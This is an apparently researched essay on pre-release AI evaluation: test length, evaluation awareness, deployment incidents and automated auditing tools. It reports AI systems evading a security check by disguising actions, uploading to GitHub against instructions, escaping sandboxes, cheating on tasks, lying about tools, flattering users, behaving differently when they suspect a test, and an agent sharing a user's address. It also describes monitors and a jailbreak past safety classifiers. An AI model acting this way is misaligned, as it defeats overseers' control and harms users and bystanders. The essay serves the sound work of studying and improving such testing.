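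That work is slow, and the models are already well past 16 hours in some fields. METR's contribution to the Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, relies partly on an internal Anthropic benchmark of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The model solved a clear majority of them. thezvi's impression is that METR could run few tests of its own and relied on nearly anecdotal evidence. The benchmark also measures capability, not whether the model stays within its permissions.

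METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, and a model may finish a 16-hour task much faster. How long the model itself runs is a separate problem for testers. Anthropic had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. An evaluator with three days could not see one such run finish, however many chips the laboratory provided. In 90 days, testers could complete eleven in a row, changing each one in response to the last.

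Eleven runs are still very few. By the same 3/n formula, testers would need 300 clean runs to be confident that fewer than 1% go wrong. If each run uses 1,000 agents for eight days, that comes to 2.4 million agent-days. If the task took two days instead of eight, an evaluator could start all 300 runs at once and finish them within a three-day window, but would have only one day to read 300 two-day records and no time for a second attempt.

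A long test finds more than many short ones only if the risk of misbehavior depends on what has already happened in the run, for example because the model has forgotten an early instruction, collected passwords along the way, or grown more inclined to try forbidden methods after the permitted ones failed. If a model instead had a 0.1% chance of misbehaving in any given hour, regardless of what happened before, it would have about a 17% chance of misbehaving at least once over eight days, or 192 hours. Running 192 separate one-hour tests would be just as likely to reveal the problem, and a laboratory could run them in parallel and finish in an hour.

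Existing tests missed the behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model of July 2026, which suggests that history does matter. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match real use in both how long the model works and what it works on. It also wants safeguards to assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. Steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody authorised, and a one-hour test may end before they do.

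Testers could save time by giving a model a record of earlier work and having it continue the task from there. This is a reasonable compromise if the record is convincing. But the model did not make the earlier decisions itself, and it may notice that.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

More runs and longer tasks help less if the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers at Apollo and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, measured this ability in 2025 by showing nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while human reviewers scored 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often.

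That study asked the models a direct question, but a model that can answer it correctly may never consider during an ordinary task whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore used three measures on GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judge whether it came from a test. They checked whether GPT-5.2 had written in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the overseers will judge or reward an answer.

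| Type of transcript | Separate copy judges it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding ability) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

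The model counted as aware of being tested in 27%, 62% or practically all of the same scheming tests, depending on the measure. A single percentage means little unless the laboratory explains what it counted. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Testers can remove such clues fairly easily.

A model's awareness of being tested can also increase during training. OpenAI and Apollo reported in September 2025 that the share of test runs in which a model voiced awareness of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Testers using an early checkpoint may therefore underestimate how readily the released version will recognise their tests.

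Newer models voice their suspicions more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity in each transcript of its automated audit. A judge then scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal activity connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%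 for Opus 5.

These four figures come from the same method, so the increase probably reflects a change in the models. The figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview in *Overview*, an outside summary of that model's system card, does not belong at the start of this series. It covers transcripts in which the model privately considered whether it was in a test, and doing so need not affect any choice.

cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The affected choice might be a minor one, or it might be the very choice the audit was examining. Readers who learn only that the figure has risen to 43% know that they should trust the audit less, but not how much less.

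### What awareness does to the results

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models OpenAI compared were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in real programming work. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect the opposite, that models will behave better in a test than in real use.

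The models mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones. But what they believed the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick.

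Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions to see whether these beliefs caused the difference. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its score. Telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the score. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, which matched test cases with real ones only approximately.

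peralice found the more familiar pattern in Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The two results are compatible, because peralice's line also hinted at the purpose of the test. It was a single, fairly artificial task, however, so the numbers may not apply to others.

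If Fable 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a behavioural test, some of Anthropic's improvement on the weakened sandbox could also come from suspicion. Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, had both the lowest escape rate and the highest rate of voiced suspicion. Better training probably explains part of the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but the published figures do not separate the two causes.

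Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as Kumari describes it, raises the possibility that a model does poorly on a test of deception because it is reluctant to be dishonest. Testers would then underestimate its ability to deceive, which it might use in other circumstances.

Longer testing does not remove errors of this kind. If a model succeeds in 46% of test runs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 runs and about one with 10,000. But if the model behaves 20 points better in real use because it no longer misunderstands the purpose, the larger test will still be wrong by about 20 points, and its smaller margin of error will make the wrong result look more reliable.

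More time helps if testers use it to make the test harder to recognise. They can replace invented documents with realistic ones, check that simulated tools give consistent answers, and then measure whether the model still notices that it is being tested. They have to repeat this for new models, since OpenAI has found that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may seem obviously artificial to the next. Testers can build an environment in advance, but they have to run the new model in it to find out whether it is convincing.

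In OpenAI's comparison, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test could help rank models even though it was wrong about how often each one would ignore a warning.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) argues that researchers still have a chance to study this reasoning directly in current models. If later models stop writing it down, testers will depend more on newer methods that are harder to check, such as Anthropic's examination of internal activity.

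### Is time the bottleneck, or the science?

The evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 were concerned about both the time available for testing and the limits of the tests themselves. Dave Kasten thought testers were not getting enough time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more concerned that people may not learn much from the results about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI system. She thought evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system built around it and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

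Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, an extra month of testing each model would not solve the problem, though years of research might.

But some of the recent failures happened because evaluators had too little time. SecureBio and the British institute ran out of time while testing Astra, and Apollo could not develop its experiments for Opus 4.6 before the release. With more time, all three could have learned more without a scientific breakthrough.

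Researchers' current methods are imperfect, but they have still produced important findings about alignment. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety, although he leads an association of evaluators and may be inclined to think so. Mallen, despite his doubts, believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal beyond the task.

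An extra month would probably be most useful to evaluators who already know what they want to do. The second and third months would be worthwhile if testers used them to investigate surprises, build more realistic environments and test fixes. Addressing the difficulty Reuel describes requires research that continues between releases, which a laboratory can support without delaying any particular model.

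The most direct way to measure the value of a longer test would be to give the same model to two equally skilled teams, one for a week and one for three months, and compare what they found. An easier way would be for laboratories to publish the day of testing on which they found each serious problem. If they found nearly all of them in the first two weeks, a 90-day test would be hard to justify. If testers were still finding new kinds of misbehaviour in the third month, a laboratory that stopped after two weeks would leave them for its staff or customers to find.

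## What does live deployment reveal, and when is it too late?

Staff and customers have found faults that tests missed, sometimes within days of getting a model. OpenAI takes this as a reason to release models in steps and correct them as it goes. This works well when a fault does little damage before the laboratory notices and undoes it. But some of the dangers that worry people most about advanced AI could do serious damage before then.

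### The case for iterative deployment

Customers give a model more work, and more unusual work, than testers could. Failures too rare to appear in a test can occur many times a day on a large service. Real work also looks less like a test, so evaluation awareness should distort the results less.

Releasing often also keeps each step small, so experience with the last model remains a useful guide to the next. A laboratory that released nothing for two years would face all its surprises at once, with no recent experience of how people use its models, and the public would have had no time to adjust. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI's stated aims, which include giving society time to adjust and learning about safety and misuse.

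A failure in real use can also become a test for later models. OpenAI built tests from real incidents and found that when it improved a model's results on them, the model also behaved more safely in actual use. This matters because a lab could train a model to pass such tests without changing its behavior elsewhere. But OpenAI published no figures for the improvement.

Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a related case for releasing safety policies early and revising them repeatedly. Karnofsky compares AI with nuclear power, where risk assessors can quantify a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. The possible dangers of AI are broader and vaguer, and nobody can study the most dangerous systems until they exist. Mature risk management could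 take decades to develop. He wants companies to adopt imperfect policies now, notice what goes wrong and keep revising them, much as they already do with products. He suggests that critics pay less attention to a policy's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether the revisions settle the questions it left open.

Karnofsky is writing about risk-management practices, not about releasing models. A company can replace a weak testing policy next month, and the policy does harm only if a dangerous model gets through in the meantime, whereas a faulty model can do harm as soon as customers start using it. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still want a long test before each release, since the test could be one of the practices that companies try out and improve.

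### GPT-4o and the flattery that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. It also encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

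The update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned people who set out to do harm. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

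A few of the experts who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch did think this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favourable numbers. It launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days.

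Running the same tests for longer would probably have made little difference. OpenAI could have run the A/B test for months and still counted users' approval of flattery as success. It later admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so a longer trial that measured something other than approval might have helped.

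A better test would have been fairly simple to run, since testers could have given the old and new versions the same bad plans and mistaken beliefs and counted how often each version agreed with them. The experts' unease was a good reason to build such a test, and a delay of a week or so might have been enough. OpenAI needed someone to follow up on that unease, which a strict launch date makes less likely.

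Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a rough measurement or expert judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little change. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI has since held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour, which "didn't quite meet the bar".

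The April release was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A laboratory that reserved its long tests for new model generations would test an update like this only briefly.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI discovered the faults in its long-running 2026 model while only its own staff were using it. The company had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and had announced in about May that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user. This one often kept looking for a way around it, as when it uploaded its results to GitHub against instructions.

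In another task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it disguised its actions so the check no longer recognised them. It wrote openly, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was avoiding the check. Safeguards that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to catching this.

OpenAI paused internal use and looked for causes. One cause was that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

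OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of this misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed case was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating fits the result, but the attempt looks more serious.

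OpenAI then restored access for some staff, and over the next several weeks it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but access was still limited, and OpenAI would learn of such an attempt mainly through the monitoring it was evaluating.

The model had taken an hour to find the weakness it used for the GitHub upload. An evaluator with only three days of access could have seen something similar if the test had let the model work for an hour or more on a task that tempted it to break the rules. OpenAI learned from internal use that its test runs were too short for this kind of model. It can now give later models longer runs without necessarily adding months to testing.

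### A keyboard sale arranged by Meta's Muse

On 22 September 2026, Meta released Muse, an AI agent it sells as a personal assistant, in the United States. Within days, Muse had sent a stranger to a user's home. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, had let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Muse accepted a low offer from a buyer called Usman, gave him Robb's address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard that evening.

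Usman came with his wife and daughter and thought he had been writing to Robb the whole time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays a report by the *Guardian*. While he waited outside, Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about the visit and never came down. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, working from Robb's screenshots, reports that Usman left after about 20 minutes and gave Robb a negative rating.

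It isn't clear that Muse broke a rule. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but he told the *Guardian* he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that Muse might have acted on authorisation it already had. Meta has said that Muse asks before taking sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* suggests that Muse treated the pickup as part of the task Robb had already approved.

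Meta could have tested for this before release, since it had named such negotiations among Muse's uses. A tester could have staged a sale with a colleague as the buyer and watched whether the agent asked before giving out the address. It is harder to stage real users' own ideas of what they have agreed to. Robb thought he was telling Muse where the keyboard was, but Muse acted as if he had approved sending people there.

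### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June 2026 to comply with a US government order, not because the model had misbehaved. The model had strong safeguards against misuse, but researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of this, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

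Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company also said it had seen no evidence of a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day.

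The suspension is weak evidence about alignment, because people had got past a filter and Fable 5 had done what they asked. But the episode does show how quickly a laboratory can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 pm Eastern time on 12 June and ran a script to see when it would end. His requests began to fail at 9:59 pm.

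Customers had already forced a different change to Fable 5. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic gave up covert limits on the model's capabilities on 10 June, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic had chosen those limits itself, so it could not have learned from testing the model whether customers would accept them.

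### When a laboratory can learn safely from use

Suppose a fault causes r failures a day and each failure does harm h. The laboratory takes d days to recognise the fault and another s days to stop it. By then, the fault has done r × h × (d + s) of harm, and some of that harm may continue afterwards. Learning from use is acceptable only if the total harm is small compared with the benefits of releasing the model.

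This gives four conditions. Each failure must do little harm, and someone must be able to recognize it as a failure, since otherwise d has no limit. The laboratory must detect failures quickly and be able to reverse the release quickly, without much lasting damage.

The GPT-4o update met these conditions fairly well. Users could see the flattery, OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days of starting the release, and it had the earlier version ready to restore. But the harm may not have been small for everyone, and OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health. If the update had seriously hurt one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would have hurt 500 people.

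Starting with fewer users reduces the harm but takes more time. In the table, a fault occurs once in a million conversations. The laboratory recognises it after ten failures, then takes one more day to withdraw the model.

| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100 million | 1 million |
| Failures a day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the tenth failure | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
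| Further failures before withdrawal | 100 | 1 |
| Total failures | 110 | 11 |

The smaller release takes almost ten days longer to reveal the fault but prevents 99 of the 110 failures. A laboratory that releases a model every 56 days has time for that delay. But the calculation assumes that the chosen users resemble everyone else. A group of software companies, for example, would reveal little about how lonely people talk to a chatbot. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to a small group before the full release and treated the group's approval as a reason to go ahead.

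Harm that builds slowly is harder to catch, even if the laboratory chooses its users carefully. If people come to depend on a chatbot over six months, they may have used three or four models by then. The laboratory would struggle to work out which one caused the problem, and would probably have replaced it already. Short release intervals therefore leave less time for tests and also make it harder to learn from live use.

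### Severe misuse

A single attack on a power grid could do more harm than anything a laboratory learned from it could justify. Attackers also have good reason to hide what they do, so the laboratory might not find out which model they used, or even that they used one.

Defenders of iterative deployment reply that they do not propose to learn about such dangers by letting them happen. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. It also deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches only material blocked as a precaution.

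Anthropic also wants its own staff and partners to find serious jailbreaks before criminals do. It has proposed rating each jailbreak partly by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, and partly by how easily others could find and use it. The most serious would get an immediate response.

This reply is reasonable, but it puts much of the burden back on testing before release. A laboratory must know what a model can do before deciding which abilities to keep from the public. OpenAI acknowledged a limit of this kind in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now calls for "extreme caution" and says the company will hold back further scaling as needed. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would also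 require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. So OpenAI would want evidence of safety before the biggest steps and would keep learning from use in between.

### Published weights

A rollback works only while the developer controls every copy of the model. Some developers publish their models' weights (parameters) for anyone to download and run. If such a developer finds a serious fault a week later, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The US government could have Fable 5 switched off for everyone in an evening, but no government could be sure of doing that with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

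Supporters of publishing weights can answer that it lets many more people study the model and fix its faults, and that it adds little danger if equally capable models are already public. A developer could first run the model on its own computers for several months, then publish the weights only after correcting the faults users found.

A hosted trial like this would catch some faults, but it would not reproduce every condition the model could run in after its weights are published. On the developer's computers, filters check requests and staff can ban abusive customers. People who download the weights can run the model without those filters and train it further for purposes the developer would have refused. The developer therefore also needs to test the model without filters and after such training, before publishing the weights.

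### Behaviour hidden from monitors

Correcting visible failures can make the remaining ones harder to see. If a laboratory penalises a model whenever it catches the model cheating, known incidents fall whether the model has stopped cheating or only learned to hide it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models trained by current methods sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself.

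OpenAI's long-running model was an easy case because it wrote down what it was doing and why. To catch models that disclose less, OpenAI relies on its detectors of internal activity and its automated investigators. The company tested this system on recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into the site, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When another model reached the live internet during training in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began examining the alert three minutes later.

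Those times are short enough to prevent a good deal of harm. The July replay is weaker evidence than the September incident, which was new, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July attack and knew what to look for. But both models were running on OpenAI's research systems, where the company can stop them, and neither result is much evidence about a model that has learned to evade the monitors. A customer may also give a released model access to computers that OpenAI cannot see.

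### People who never agreed to take part

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb knew he was trying an experimental product and said he went into it "like a guinea pig". Usman had not made that choice, and neither had the people who used ChatGPT in April 2025 after OpenAI changed the model without announcing it.

Defenders of learning from live deployment can reply that every new product has some faults that only users will discover, and that a company can ask for volunteers and tell everyone else about changes. OpenAI promised to do both after the GPT-4o update. Volunteer testing works well for a chatbot whose mistakes mainly affect the person using it. It helps less with an agent that writes to strangers, because the volunteer cannot consent for the people who receive the messages.

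An earlier Meta product raised the same problem. Muse Image, released on 7 July 2026, let people generate pictures from any public Instagram account, and Meta did not necessarily notify the account's owner. Meta withdrew the feature within days. Users had been able to opt out, but this did not apply to pictures already made, which could remain available, according to Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* (2026).

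Companies can protect strangers better by limiting what an agent may do without asking. The agent could tell people they are dealing with an AI, and wait for its user's approval before sharing an address or arranging a meeting. After the failed sale, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. Meta could have made that the default before release.

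## Can automated and simulated tests do the work of months?

Live deployment reveals faults because customers make requests that testers never thought of. OpenAI now gets some of this information before release by giving a new model the requests that customers sent to an older one. Laboratories have also partly automated writing tests, reading the results and repairing faults. These methods are fast, but they work best on fairly common faults that appear in short conversations.

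### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They randomly sample past ChatGPT conversations, from which software has removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The model OpenAI is considering for release then writes the next response. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to add up some figures, and it falsely claimed to have looked up the answer. The researchers can give GPT-5.4 the same request and see whether it makes the same false claim.

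An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before. GPT-5 then checks each response for 20 known kinds, such as hateful content, made-up facts and lying about tools. If it finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 responses, the forecast for live use is also 25 in 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results.

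OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 200,000 conversations with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

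| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. A laboratory with that forecast could retrain the model before release. Another fault was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But the forecast of how common it would be in a later model was 21 times too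 low.

### Was it better than ordinary tests?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts. They looked at the 13 cases, across three releases, in which the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the standard test in seven.

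The simulation had a harder time beating the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed a lot. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a laboratory doesn't know in advance which behaviours will show them.

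OpenAI correctly describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, since the researchers recorded them before seeing the results. But the forecasts in the main analysis date from 20 April 2026, more than six weeks after the model's release. The researchers had improved the simulation in the meantime, without looking at the outcomes. Their original forecasts, from March, did not beat either the difficult prompts or the previous model's rates by a statistically significant margin. The results are good evidence that the method can predict a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have known on launch day.

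Most of the largest errors seem fixable. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own recent conversations, some simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the simulation had to be the cause, not a change in what people asked. They think the main problem was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

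The simulation largely avoids evaluation awareness as well. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged 5.12% of simulated conversations to be tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Metagaming appeared in 0.076% of them, a little less often than in real use. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun. A new model has to continue from another model's replies, and might notice the difference.

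### New uses, long conversations and agents

Old conversations contain only what people asked of old models, so they lack the new requests customers will make when a laboratory releases a model that can run for days or use a new tool. The sample also left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about these cases.

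The simulation usually replaces only one response. It can show that a model would encourage a lonely person to depend on it at a given moment, but not how the two would affect each other over the following month. OpenAI's forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, perhaps partly for this reason, but early experiments with several simulated turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

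These tests also cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that sends 100 million responses a day, such a behaviour could occur almost 500 times a day.

Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model acting on live systems could do the damage testers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate each tool's responses. They used about 120,000 coding jobs that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4. The simulating model could consult the record of the original job, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from similar tools and read-only network services.

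To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending of the same job and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Using this method before release, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. It released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 despite this forecast.

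The original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. Simulated tools also have only the weaknesses that another model includes in the simulation. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a real hole in its sandbox, and a simulated sandbox might not have had that hole.

Outside evaluators can use a version of the method without seeing private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 63.9% of the time the results correctly showed which of two models would do better, only modestly better than chance. But an evaluator with three days of access could prepare the conversations beforehand.

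### Automated auditing with Petri and Bloom

Deployment simulation shows how a model handles ordinary requests. Testers have to invent situations to find out what it does under unusual pressure. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates most of this work. A person writes a short instruction, for example to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the model will switch off a monitoring system. An AI auditor then plays the administrator, invents the files and tools, and talks to the model. If the model refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

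A separate AI judge scores each conversation on up to 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid shutdown. People then read the conversations with the most worrying scores. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions with each of five auditors, which produced 555 conversations for each of 14 models. If a person needed 20 minutes to read one conversation, all 555 would take 185 hours, or more than four working weeks, while the 30 with the most worrying scores would take ten hours.

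Petri runs in minutes. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The second attempt was easier because the researchers already knew what they wanted, and Petri still needs people to decide that. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying ones that people supplied.

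*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. One AI agent studies a description of the behaviour, and others write scenarios, act them out with the model and score the results. The researchers designed and produced tests of four behaviours in a few days, then ran them on 16 models.

They also compared the judge's scores with their own on 40 conversations that they had scored by hand. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores (1 would mean the same order), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that these models made. Forty conversations are also too few to show how often a judge misses something rare.

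In another check, Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten odd habits, then used Bloom to compare them with the normal versions. Bloom detected a difference for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often.

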